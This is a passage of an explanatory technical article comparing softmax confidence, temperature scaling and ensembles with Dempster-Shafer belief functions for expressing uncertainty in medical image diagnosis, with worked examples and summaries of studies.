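# Evidential and belief-function uncertainty in medical image diagnosis, compared with softmax confidence and ensembles

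## Why can a softmax probability mislead a clinician?

Medical image classifiers assign an X-ray, a retinal photograph or a microscope slide to one of a fixed list of diagnoses. Today they are almost always neural networks, and most of them output a probability along with the diagnosis. Hospitals would like to act on that probability, for instance by letting the software handle the images where it is high and sending the rest to a specialist. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies whether such numbers are reliable enough for this use. To address the defects of a single probability, belief-function methods and their neural-network version, evidential deep learning, add a second number called the ignorance mass. This is the share of belief that the model does not assign to any particular diagnosis. The main alternatives are the ordinary single probability,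 either raw or corrected after training, and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks.

### From raw scores to a probability

A network that distinguishes K diagnoses ends in K raw scores, the logits, which can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. In the notation of Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, the probability of diagnosis k is

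$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for that diagnosis. The results are all positive and sum to one. The classifier's answer is the diagnosis with the largest probability, and that largest probability is the softmax confidence.

Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray logits of 4 for pneumonia and 1 for no pneumonia. The softmax probability of pneumonia is $e^4 / (e^4 + e^1)$, which is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7), or 0.953. Another X-ray with logits of 104 and 101 also gets 0.953, because every term in the fraction is larger by the same factor, $e^{100}$, which cancels. Softmax keeps the differences between the logits but discards their overall level. Mattei and Loureiro therefore call it non-invertible, meaning that the logits can't be recovered from the probabilities.

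Standard training penalises the network only through the softmax output, which does not depend on the overall level of the scores. Training therefore gives that level no meaning, so softmax is not discarding a measure of what the network knows. A method that reads the size of the scores as an amount of evidence has to train the network differently.

The differences between logits depend on their scale. Doubling the logits from (4, 1) to (8, 2) widens the gap from 3 to 6 and raises the confidence from 0.953 to 0.998. Anything that scales up the logits therefore raises the confidence, even if the image holds no better evidence of pneumonia.

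### What the single number leaves out

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the model has. For example, a faint shadow at the base of the lung on a noisy bedside X-ray may be early pneumonia or overlapping tissue, and more training X-rays would not settle which, though a better instrument might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A network trained only on pneumonia patients and healthy people has this kind of uncertainty about an X-ray showing tuberculosis, even if a radiologist could read the image easily. *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2022), a review of 130 imaging papers, lists the common sources of epistemic uncertainty: another hospital, another machine, an image artefact, or a disease absent from training.

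A softmax probability of 0.5 could come from either X-ray. According to Lambert and colleagues, softmax probabilities reflect only aleatoric uncertainty, because they describe a distribution over diagnoses for one fixed set of network weights and don't account for other weights that would have fitted the training data about as well. Kurz, Hauser and colleagues (2022) take the same view in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*. In *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) fault all probabilistic models for failing to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. This criticism holds for a single softmax output but seems too sweeping for ensembles and Bayesian networks, which use many sets of weights, because disagreement among their predictions may reflect epistemic uncertainty.

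Softmax confidence may often drop on a strange image, but nothing in how softmax is computed guarantees that it will. For one very common type of network, there is a proof that confidence can rise instead.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's softmax confidence tends to 1 as almost any input image is scaled up. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If all the pixel values of an image are multiplied by a growing factor, the input eventually stays inside one region. Each logit then changes linearly with the factor, and the gap between the top logit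 and the others keeps growing. Softmax confidence depends on these gaps, so it tends to 1. The theorem requires only the mild condition that no region gives the logits of two diagnoses exactly the same slopes.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image therefore cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. So the theorem does not imply that a scan from an unfamiliar machine must get a confidence of 0.99. It does show that these networks have no built-in tendency to become less certain as inputs become stranger. Some other designs have this tendency. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes once the input is far from every example.

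Fixes exist for ordinary networks too, but they change the network or its training. Hein and colleagues trained their networks to spread probability evenly across the classes on noise images, which also lowered confidence on unrelated images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the output and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training data.

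### Calibration, and what one temperature can do

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

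Calibration describes groups of predictions, but a doctor is diagnosing one patient. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,000 diagnoses at a confidence of 0.95, about 50 of them will be wrong, and the doctor can't tell which ones from the confidence score because all 1,000 have the same score.

Guo and colleagues also popularised the simplest fix, temperature scaling. After training, the developer divides all logits by one positive number T before applying softmax. With logits of 4 and 1, a temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the confidence from 0.953 to 0.818, while a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap and raises the confidence to 0.998. The developer picks the T that maximises the likelihood of the true labels in a held-out set of images, which takes a fraction of a second. The diagnoses stay the same because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change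 which one is largest.

Fitting the temperature requires suitable images. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every confidence to 1. With a small set this can happen by luck, and the correction then makes the model more overconfident. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 to prevent this. The labels matter too, because doctors often disagree about the same image. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a way to calibrate on noisy labels and reports results comparable to those with clean ones.

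Even a well-fitted temperature cannot single out an unfamiliar image, because the same number is applied to every image. If a textbook pneumonia and a tuberculosis case both produce logits of 4 and 1, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence for both to 0.818. With two possible diagnoses, the ranking of images from most to least confident never changes. With more than two, the ranking can shift somewhat because the confidence then depends on all the logits, but the correction still uses no information about the image beyond those logits. The theorem about distant inputs also still holds, because a gap between logits that grows without limit continues to do so when divided by a fixed temperature.

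An extreme case comes from *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026), which asked MedGemma, a medical model that handles both images and text, to state its confidence about patches of bowel tissue. This confidence is put into words and is not a softmax output, but the arithmetic of scaling is the same. The stated confidences were almost constant, whether the answers were right or wrong. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.553 to 0.106, with a fitted temperature of 200, the highest the search allowed, but the confidence remained as useless as before for telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper rightly draws no conclusion about calibration from the lower error.

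### The same image in a different clinic

A probability can also be wrong when the image resembles those the network was trained on. Suppose a classifier is calibrated in a hospital where half the patients have the disease, and it gives one image a 0.90 probability of disease. Suppose also that images like this one appear in 18% of ill patients and 2% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients at that hospital, 90 of the 500 ill patients and 10 of the 500 healthy ones would have such an image, so 0.90 is correct.

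Suppose the same software is used in a screening clinic where 5% of people are ill, and the images are otherwise alike. Among 1,000 people, 50 are ill and 9 of them have such an image. Of the 950 healthy people, 19 have one. A person with this image now has a 9 in 28 chance of disease, or about 0.32, but the classifier still outputs 0.90 because it receives only the image.

Temperature scaling cannot correct for the change in prevalence. It divides the gap between the two logits by a positive number, so a positive gap stays positive and a probability of 0.90 can never fall below 0.50. The right correction is to add a constant to one of the logits. In this case, that means subtracting about 2.94 from the disease logit, a figure calculated from the two prevalences. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) also found, on 30 medical image tasks, that a single temperature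 did not correct for a change in prevalence, while a bias term combined with the local prevalence did.

An ignorance mass does not by itself correct the error either. The image is of a familiar kind, so a good evidential method should report little ignorance. It might assign a belief of 0.88 to disease and 0.08 to health, leaving 0.04 uncommitted. The interval for disease would then run from 0.88 to 0.92, far above the true figure of 0.32. Evidential outputs need adjusting for local prevalence as much as softmax outputs do.

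Real differences in prevalence are often smaller than in this example. Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, developed classifiers for diabetic eye disease on an Indian dataset in which 40.6% of images showed disease that needed referral, and tested them on a French dataset in which 26.2% did. By the same arithmetic, a calibrated probability of 0.90 on the first dataset would correspond to about 0.82 on the second if only prevalence differed. Usually the images differ in other ways too. A screening clinic, for example, tends to see earlier and fainter disease than a hospital. *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (2025) reports that correcting for prevalence does not always help in classifying cell images.

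### Are medical classifiers in fact overconfident?

The belief that neural networks are overconfident goes back largely to Guo and colleagues. On a standard set of everyday photographs, they measured a calibration error of 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for a much older five-layer design. They argue that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by widening the gaps between logits. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities became less well calibrated.

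Recent results on softmax confidence in medical images are mixed. The fitted temperature shows whether the raw confidences were too high (a value above 1) or too low (a value below 1). Several 2026 studies report this temperature for images from the same source as the training data. *DUET-Net* classifies brain tumours on MRI, *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) covers chest X-rays, and *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) covers cervical cell samples.

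| Study | Images | Fitted temperature | Raw confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DUET-Net* | Brain MRI | 1.28 to 1.48 | Too high |
| Poyrazer and colleagues | Retinal photographs | 1.02 to 1.28 | Slightly too high |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 0.75 to 0.82 | Too low |
| *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* | Cervical cells | 0.25 to 0.40 | Much too low |

The chest X-ray temperatures need some caution because they are based on only 202 images, which the researchers had already used to choose between versions of each network. The cervical study's value of 0.25 was the lowest temperature it allowed, so the best value may be lower.

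Training methods probably explain much of the spread. Several popular techniques discourage extreme probabilities, including label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% with a slightly lower one, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, a 2026 study of bone lesions on X-rays, used both, among other techniques. Its sample confidences for correctly identified malignant lesions ranged from 64% to 71%, while the classifier was right on 96% of images overall. The study presents these lower confidences as an expected result of the training methods, not a deficiency. A handful of samples cannot show how the confidences behaved on average, but a doctor who takes "68% malignant" at face value could still be misled into doubting the diagnosis too much.

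Overconfidence is easier to find when the images come from a different source than the training data. The retinal classifiers of Poyrazer and colleagues were well calibrated on internal test images, but on the French images their confidence exceeded their accuracy by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues, whose networks were underconfident on internal test images, found an average confidence of 0.70 to 0.83 on the wrong answers at an outside hospital. These values are less extreme than they look because confidence can't be below 0.5 when there are two possible answers. The network with the highest value, 0.83, had a calibration error of only 0.022 on the same images, which shows that a model can be nearly calibrated on average and still be confident in its mistakes.

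A low overall calibration error can also hide poor calibration on one class. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined models that diagnose from several kinds of clinical data at once. For one condition, a model with an overall calibration error of 2.3% had a calibration error of 24.9% on the positive class, the patients a doctor most wants to catch.

Models that answer questions about images in free text look worse, but evidence about them is only indirectly relevant to softmax. These models have no single, obvious prediction probability, as *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) points out. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested six such models on brain MRI, and the most accurate was also the most overconfident when wrong.

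### The recalibrated baseline

Defenders of softmax can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that nobody has to use the raw probability. In *DUET-Net*, temperature scaling removed over two thirds of the calibration error on all three datasets, for example from 0.072 to 0.023. On cervical cells, it removed 85 to 95% of the error for every network and ensemble size, according to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a follow-up by the same team. It also reduced the calibration error of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. In each case, it required fitting only one number and left the diagnoses unchanged.

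An evidential method may therefore be better calibrated than a raw softmax only because the softmax was not temperature-scaled. Temperature scaling is much less dependable on data from a different source than the data used to fit it. On the French retinal images, temperatures fitted on the Indian data changed the calibration error by at most 0.014, and they made it slightly worse for one of the three networks. For the chest X-ray networks, where the fitted temperatures were below 1, scaling raised the confidence on wrong answers in all four comparisons. Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MVC-Bench*, ran more than 1,638 experiments with image classifiers built on vision-language models and found no correction method, including temperature scaling, that was reliable both on data from the original source and on outside datasets.

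Recalibrated softmax is a strong baseline on familiar images but a weaker one on unfamiliar images, where an ignorance mass should be most useful. A fair comparison gives both methods the same held-out images for fitting and, if the software is moving to a new clinic, the same information about how common the disease is there.

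## How do ensembles estimate uncertainty, and how are the methods scored?

Temperature scaling adjusts the output of one trained network, whereas an ensemble compares the outputs of several networks that fit the training images about equally well. If their probabilities for a new image differ widely, the diagnosis depends on which network the developer trained, which a single softmax output would not show.

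### Training a deep ensemble

The standard method comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). The developer makes several copies of one network, typically five, and gives each copy different random starting weights. Each copy then trains separately on the whole training set, in its own random order. To diagnose a new image, the developer runs it through every copy and averages the probabilities. If five networks give pneumonia probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, the ensemble's probability is 0.74.

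The random starting weights and image order are enough to make the copies differ. Ensembles of decision trees usually get their variety by training each tree on its own random sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that neural networks performed worse when trained this way. A random sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct training images, and deep networks benefit from seeing them all.

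The members of a medical ensemble often start from the same weights, already trained on everyday photographs, which probably makes them more alike than intended. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, started all five of their networks this way and varied only the random seed.

Most of the benefit of an ensemble comes from the first few networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

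### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which reduces overfitting. Developers normally stop using it after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The developer runs the same image through the network many times, with different units off each time, then averages the probabilities and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. A network that already uses dropout needs no retraining.

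Gal and Ghahramani prove that training with dropout approximates, sometimes only loosely, Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible set of network parameters by how well it explains the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more plausible to view dropout as an ensemble whose members share most of their parameters, because a proper Bayesian answer has to depend on the data and developers often fix the dropout rate in advance.

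In their own tests, networks trained on handwritten digits had to classify letters, which were absent from their training data. Monte Carlo dropout remained highly confident about some letters, while the deep ensemble became less certain as it gained members. Medical results vary more. Among the 22 studies that Kurz and colleagues reviewed, one on breast cancer slides found Monte Carlo dropout no better than plain softmax, while one on diabetic eye disease got its best results by combining dropout with an ensemble. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) also tests this combination, which leaves dropout on in every member.

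### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

An average of 0.5 can arise in two very different ways, and entropy can tell them apart. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. For two diagnoses, where one has probability p, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. For an ensemble of M members with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

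$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{MI}$$

The first part is the mean entropy of the individual members' predictions. The second is the mutual information (MI), which measures how much the prediction depends on which member makes it.

If every member gives an X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.5, the entropy of the average and the mean member entropy are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0 bits. If half the members give a second X-ray 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and its entropy is still 1 bit. But each member's entropy is only about 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. Researchers usually interpret the first X-ray as ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) and the second as one the networks did not learn to read from their training data (epistemic uncertainty). Other approaches fit a Dirichlet distribution (a probability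 distribution over lists of class probabilities) to the members' outputs, or take the range from the lowest to the highest output as an interval.

The split into aleatoric and epistemic parts is mathematically exact, but it is a less reliable guide to where uncertainty comes from. Baur, Samek and Ma (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, compared 13 uncertainty methods on a large public set of chest X-rays. For almost every method that produces several predictions per image, the two parts rose and fell together. They also tested which part better detected images they had degraded with noise, blur or masks. The epistemic part should be better at this, but for several methods the aleatoric part did as well or better. Deep ensembles were among the exceptions. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, a 2024 comparison on everyday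 photographs, found no existing method that separated the two cleanly.

### What ensembles cost

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, storage and computation of one network. Monte Carlo dropout needs less training and storage than an ensemble, but not necessarily less computation. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) ran each chest X-ray through their network 30 times, six times as many passes as a five-member ensemble needs, although the passes can run in parallel. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes deep ensembles as often prohibitively demanding in practice. How demanding they are depends on the task, since a flat X-ray takes far less computation than a three-dimensional scan.

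### When every member makes the same mistake

Disagreement reveals a gap in the training data only if the ensemble's members extrapolate differently. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to networks trained on digits, the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. An ensemble of five networks trained only on pneumonia patients and healthy people could fail on tuberculosis in the same way. If tuberculosis resembles pneumonia more than it resembles a healthy lung, all five networks may give pneumonia a probability of 0.95. The average is then 0.95, and the mutual information is zero because the networks agree.

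Members also share any flaws in their training data or training method, and averaging doesn't remove a shared error. In *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It...?*, Seelaboyina and Khan (2026) show this with chest X-rays. They trained five networks with different designs, all starting from weights learned on everyday photographs, to detect 14 findings. The training set had 77,988 X-rays, and the test set had 25,596 from 2,797 other patients. They compared these networks with EVA-X-S, a single smaller network that other researchers had first trained on about 520,000 unlabelled chest X-rays.

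The accuracy measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with a finding scores higher than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

| System | AUROC | Calibration error | Time per image | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five networks | 0.808 | 0.390 | 0.40 ms | 7 million |
| Average of all five | 0.814 | 0.397 | 1.81 ms | 217 million |
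| EVA-X-S | 0.828 | 0.012 | 0.23 ms | 22 million |

The ensemble had as bad a calibration error as its members. Because the findings were rare, training had given extra weight to the images that showed them, which has roughly the same effect as training on data where half the images show each finding. Every member therefore overstated the probabilities, and so did their average. Adjusting each member's scores with a fitted scale and offset before averaging cut the ensemble's error from 0.397 to 0.013. Training the five networks without the extra weighting also gave an error of 0.013.

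The ensemble's AUROC was 0.006 higher than its best member's, barely above the 0.005 that Seelaboyina and Khan had decided in advance to treat as negligible. One of the five networks had failed in training, which lowered the average slightly. With a successful rerun, the ensemble reached 0.817. EVA-X-S beat the ensemble only when trained with settings suited to it. It fell to 0.798 with the ensemble's settings, so a less careful comparison would have favoured the ensemble. All the results come from one dataset, with labels that software extracted from written reports. The study also did not test whether disagreement among the five networks identifies their errors, which is the main reason for using an ensemble to measure uncertainty.

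An ensemble also does not stay calibrated when the source of the images changes. The thyroid ensemble of Sadib and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.014 on images from the dataset used to develop it. On a second dataset, with a much lower share of malignant nodules, an ensemble built the same way had an error of 0.190. The researchers' rule for referring doubtful images did respond to the change, sending 83.7% of the second dataset to a radiologist, but this caution left few images for the software to diagnose.

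### Scoring the probabilities

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, commonly 10 or 15 of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier diagnoses 100 images. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. Studies that look for several findings per image usually compare the stated probability of each finding with how often it occurs, then average over the findings.

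The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of disease and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. With more than two diagnoses, some papers sum the squared differences over the diagnoses and others average them, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. −ln(p) is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the result. Lower is better for both scores, as for ECE.

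Brier score and NLL are proper scoring rules, meaning a model gets the best expected score only by outputting the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a useless model can do well on it. Suppose half of all patients are ill and we have three classifiers. The first gives everyone a 0.51 probability of disease, regardless of the image. The second is right 90% of the time, always with a confidence of 0.99. The third is the second after temperature scaling, which lowers its confidence to 0.90.

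| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.51 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Confidence 0.99 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| Confidence 0.90 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.090 | 0.325 |

The first classifier beats the second on ECE, but the other two scores rank it last because they also depend on how well a model distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones. If 5% of patients were ill, a model could likewise get a good ECE without making that distinction, by giving every patient a probability of 0.05.

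NLL is also a check on claims about aleatoric uncertainty. Laksara and Thayasivam (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, built a nine-network ensemble for chest X-rays and reported a mean member entropy of 0.307 and a mutual information of 0.024. They concluded that most of the remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the data. But no model's expected NLL can be lower than the irreducible uncertainty, and their ensemble's NLL was 0.192. At least part of the 0.307 must therefore come from something else, most likely underconfident networks.

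### Scoring the ranking

A hospital that wants to refer doubtful cases needs uncertainty scores that are higher for wrong diagnoses than for right ones. Error-detection AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Hauke and colleagues found that confidence alone detected their network's errors with an AUROC of 0.74, and that adding the spread from Monte Carlo dropout raised it to 0.77.

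This score can be misleading when used to compare two models, because each model is judged on its own errors. A model that makes many obvious mistakes can score higher than one that makes only a few subtle ones, even though the second is safer.

OOD AUROC applies the same idea to unfamiliar images. It is the probability that an image unlike the training data, such as one showing an unseen disease or organ, has a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose, since a foot X-ray is easier to flag among chest X-rays than a chest X-ray from another hospital. The methods Baur and colleagues compared scored from 0.55 to 0.99 on artificially degraded images. Real scanner changes may be harder or easier to detect.

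The risk-coverage curve shows how a model's error rate changes as it refers fewer images. The researcher ranks the images from most to least certain and lets the model keep a growing share of them, starting with the most certain, while the rest are referred. Coverage is the share the model keeps, and risk is the error rate among those images. Suppose a model diagnoses five images, and its answers, from most to least certain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The risk is 0 after one image and after two, 1/3 after three, 1/4 after four and 2/5 after all five. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of these five values, about 0.20. If both errors had come last, the AURC would have been 0.13, the lowest possible with two errors in five images.

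A lower AURC is better, but the score reflects accuracy as well as the quality of the ranking. A model whose only error is in fourth place has an AURC of 0.09. This is better than the score of the perfectly ranked model with two errors, even though the first model's ranking is imperfect. Early errors also raise AURC sharply, because a mistake on the most certain image raises the risk at every later point. Sadib and colleagues therefore also report a variant, AUGRC, which divides the number of errors by the total number of images instead of the number the model has kept. Other studies plot accuracy instead of risk, where a higher score is better.

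### Why the scores disagree

A method can improve one of these scores and leave another unchanged or worse. All three classifiers in the table above have an error-detection AUROC of 0.5, including the perfectly calibrated one, because each gives the same confidence to every image. A model can also be overconfident on every image but still usually give lower confidence to its errors than to its correct predictions.

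Different uncertainty scores from one ensemble can also suit different tasks. On the thyroid images, Sadib and colleagues found that mutual information ranked errors less well than the ensemble's ordinary confidence, by both AURC and AUGRC. This may be because mutual information measures only disagreement between members. For the X-ray to which every member gives 0.5, mutual information is zero, so a referral rule based on it would rank the X-ray among the safest cases, even though the diagnosis has an even chance of being wrong. Mutual information may still be better for detecting unfamiliar images.

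The chest X-ray comparison by Baur and colleagues included SWAG, a method that samples several versions of a network from around the end of one training run. When they applied it to a standard convolutional network, it detected degraded images with an AUROC above 0.9 but scored 0.52, barely above chance, at identifying findings that the dataset's labels mark as uncertain. Deep ensembles were near the top on most tasks, and the researchers recommend them whenever a developer has the resources for them.

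Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) point out that, within a single training run, the version of a network that does best on one score may not do best on others, so *Torch-Uncertainty*, their software library for these methods, saves a separate version for each score. A paper that reports only one or two scores may therefore make its method look better than it is. Kurz and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to compare published results, because even two papers by the same team used different measures.

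## How do belief functions keep ignorance apart from probability?

A belief function can represent ignorance even with a single source of evidence, by leaving part of the belief uncommitted, whereas an ensemble reveals a gap in its training data only if its members disagree about an image. Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics of belief functions in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the theory in 1981 under the name Dempster-Shafer theory.

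### From a map to degrees of belief

Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, studied cases where the probabilities are known but each outcome only narrows the answer down to a set of possibilities. He illustrated this in a 1968 paper, reprinted in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (Yager and Liu, 2007), with a map of which only 80% is visible. Visible water makes up 24% of the whole map and visible land 56%. Someone picks a random point on the map. The probability that it lies in water is at least 0.24, if the hidden part is all land, and at most 0.44, if the hidden part is all water. Dempster called these the lower and upper probabilities. The method leaves the hidden 20% undivided because there is no basis for splitting it between land and water.

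Shafer applied the same arithmetic to evidence that does not come from a random draw, such as testimony. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls that this meant reserving the word "probability" for objective chances and renaming Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief".

### Masses on a chest X-ray

A belief-function analysis starts with a list of possible answers, called the frame, exactly one of which must be true. For a chest X-ray, the frame could be pneumonia, heart failure and normal, leaving aside patients who have both diseases.

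A mass function m then divides one unit of belief among sets of diagnoses. Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, define the mass on a set as the share of belief that the truth lies somewhere in that set and that the evidence does not allow anyone to assign to a smaller one. Suppose the X-ray shows some signs typical of pneumonia, some that fit either pneumonia or heart failure, and some blurring. A reader might assign these masses:

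- 0.5 to pneumonia alone
- 0.3 to the set "pneumonia or heart failure"
- 0.2 to the whole frame, which is the ignorance mass

Belief in a set of diagnoses A is the total mass on sets that lie entirely inside A. Plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap with A:

$$\text{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \text{Pl}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(B)$$

The plausibility of A is also one minus the belief that A is false. For this X-ray, the belief in pneumonia is 0.5, the mass assigned to pneumonia alone. Its plausibility is 1, because every set with mass includes pneumonia. The belief in heart failure is 0, but its plausibility is 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5.

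| Diagnosis | Belief interval | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.5 to 1 | 0.72 |
| Heart failure | 0 to 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Normal | 0 to 0.2 | 0.07 |

The last column turns the masses into ordinary probabilities by dividing each mass equally among the diagnoses in its set:

$$\text{BetP}(\omega)=\sum_{A\ni\omega}\frac{m(A)}{|A|}$$

where |A| is the number of diagnoses in A. Pneumonia gets all of the 0.5, half of the 0.3 and a third of the 0.2, which makes 0.72. Philippe Smets, a Belgian researcher with a medical degree, named this the pignistic probability, after the Latin word for a stake in a bet.

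Unlike probabilities, the beliefs in two diagnoses can add up to less than the belief that one or the other is correct. The belief in "pneumonia or heart failure" is 0.8, but the beliefs in the two diseases add up to 0.5. The remaining 0.3 supports the pair without favouring either disease.

An interval can be wider than the ignorance mass. The interval for pneumonia is 0.5 wide because it includes the 0.3 as well as the 0.2. A frame of three diagnoses has seven non-empty subsets, and a frame of 14 has 16,383, so neural networks, including Tong and colleagues', usually give mass only to single diagnoses and the whole frame. Every interval is then as wide as the ignorance mass, but the network cannot give mass to "pneumonia or heart failure, but not normal".

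Ignorance also covers only the diagnoses in the frame. If the patient has tuberculosis, which is not in the frame, a mass of 1 on the whole frame still expresses certainty that the answer is pneumonia, heart failure or normal. A developer can add an "other disease" entry, or use a version of the theory that allows mass on the empty set, meaning none of the listed diagnoses. Tong and colleagues note that for unfamiliar inputs, some methods put mass on the empty set and others put it on the whole frame.

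On the map, the masses are areas, but an X-ray has no areas to measure, so Shafer gave masses a meaning by comparing evidence to a coded message. The sender picks a code at random, and the receiver sees the message but not the code. The masses above describe evidence as strong as a message with a 0.5 chance of meaning "pneumonia", a 0.3 chance of meaning "pneumonia or heart failure" and a 0.2 chance of meaning nothing useful. Dempster and Shafer, in their foreword to Yager and Liu's collection, describe Dempster-Shafer theory as a way of using probability, although Huang and colleagues class it as non-probabilistic.

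### Balanced evidence and no evidence

Suppose a hospital has followed thousands of patients with the same X-ray appearance and found that a third had pneumonia, a third had heart failure and a third were normal. The right masses for the next such X-ray are one third on each diagnosis. Belief and plausibility are then equal, so each diagnosis's interval is just the point 1/3. Now suppose the image file is corrupt and the screen is blank. All the mass goes on the whole frame, and each diagnosis's interval runs from 0 to 1.

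A uniform probability of 1/3 describes both cases, so a doctor who sees only that number can't tell them apart. Yager and Liu make the same point about a coin. A 50% belief in heads is justified if you know the coin is fair, but if you know nothing about the coin, you can say only that it will land heads or tails.

A uniform probability also depends on how finely the developer divides the list of diagnoses. Splitting pneumonia into bacterial and viral pneumonia lowers the uniform probability of a normal X-ray from 1/3 to 1/4, even though there is no new evidence. For the blank screen, the belief interval for a normal X-ray stays at 0 to 1.

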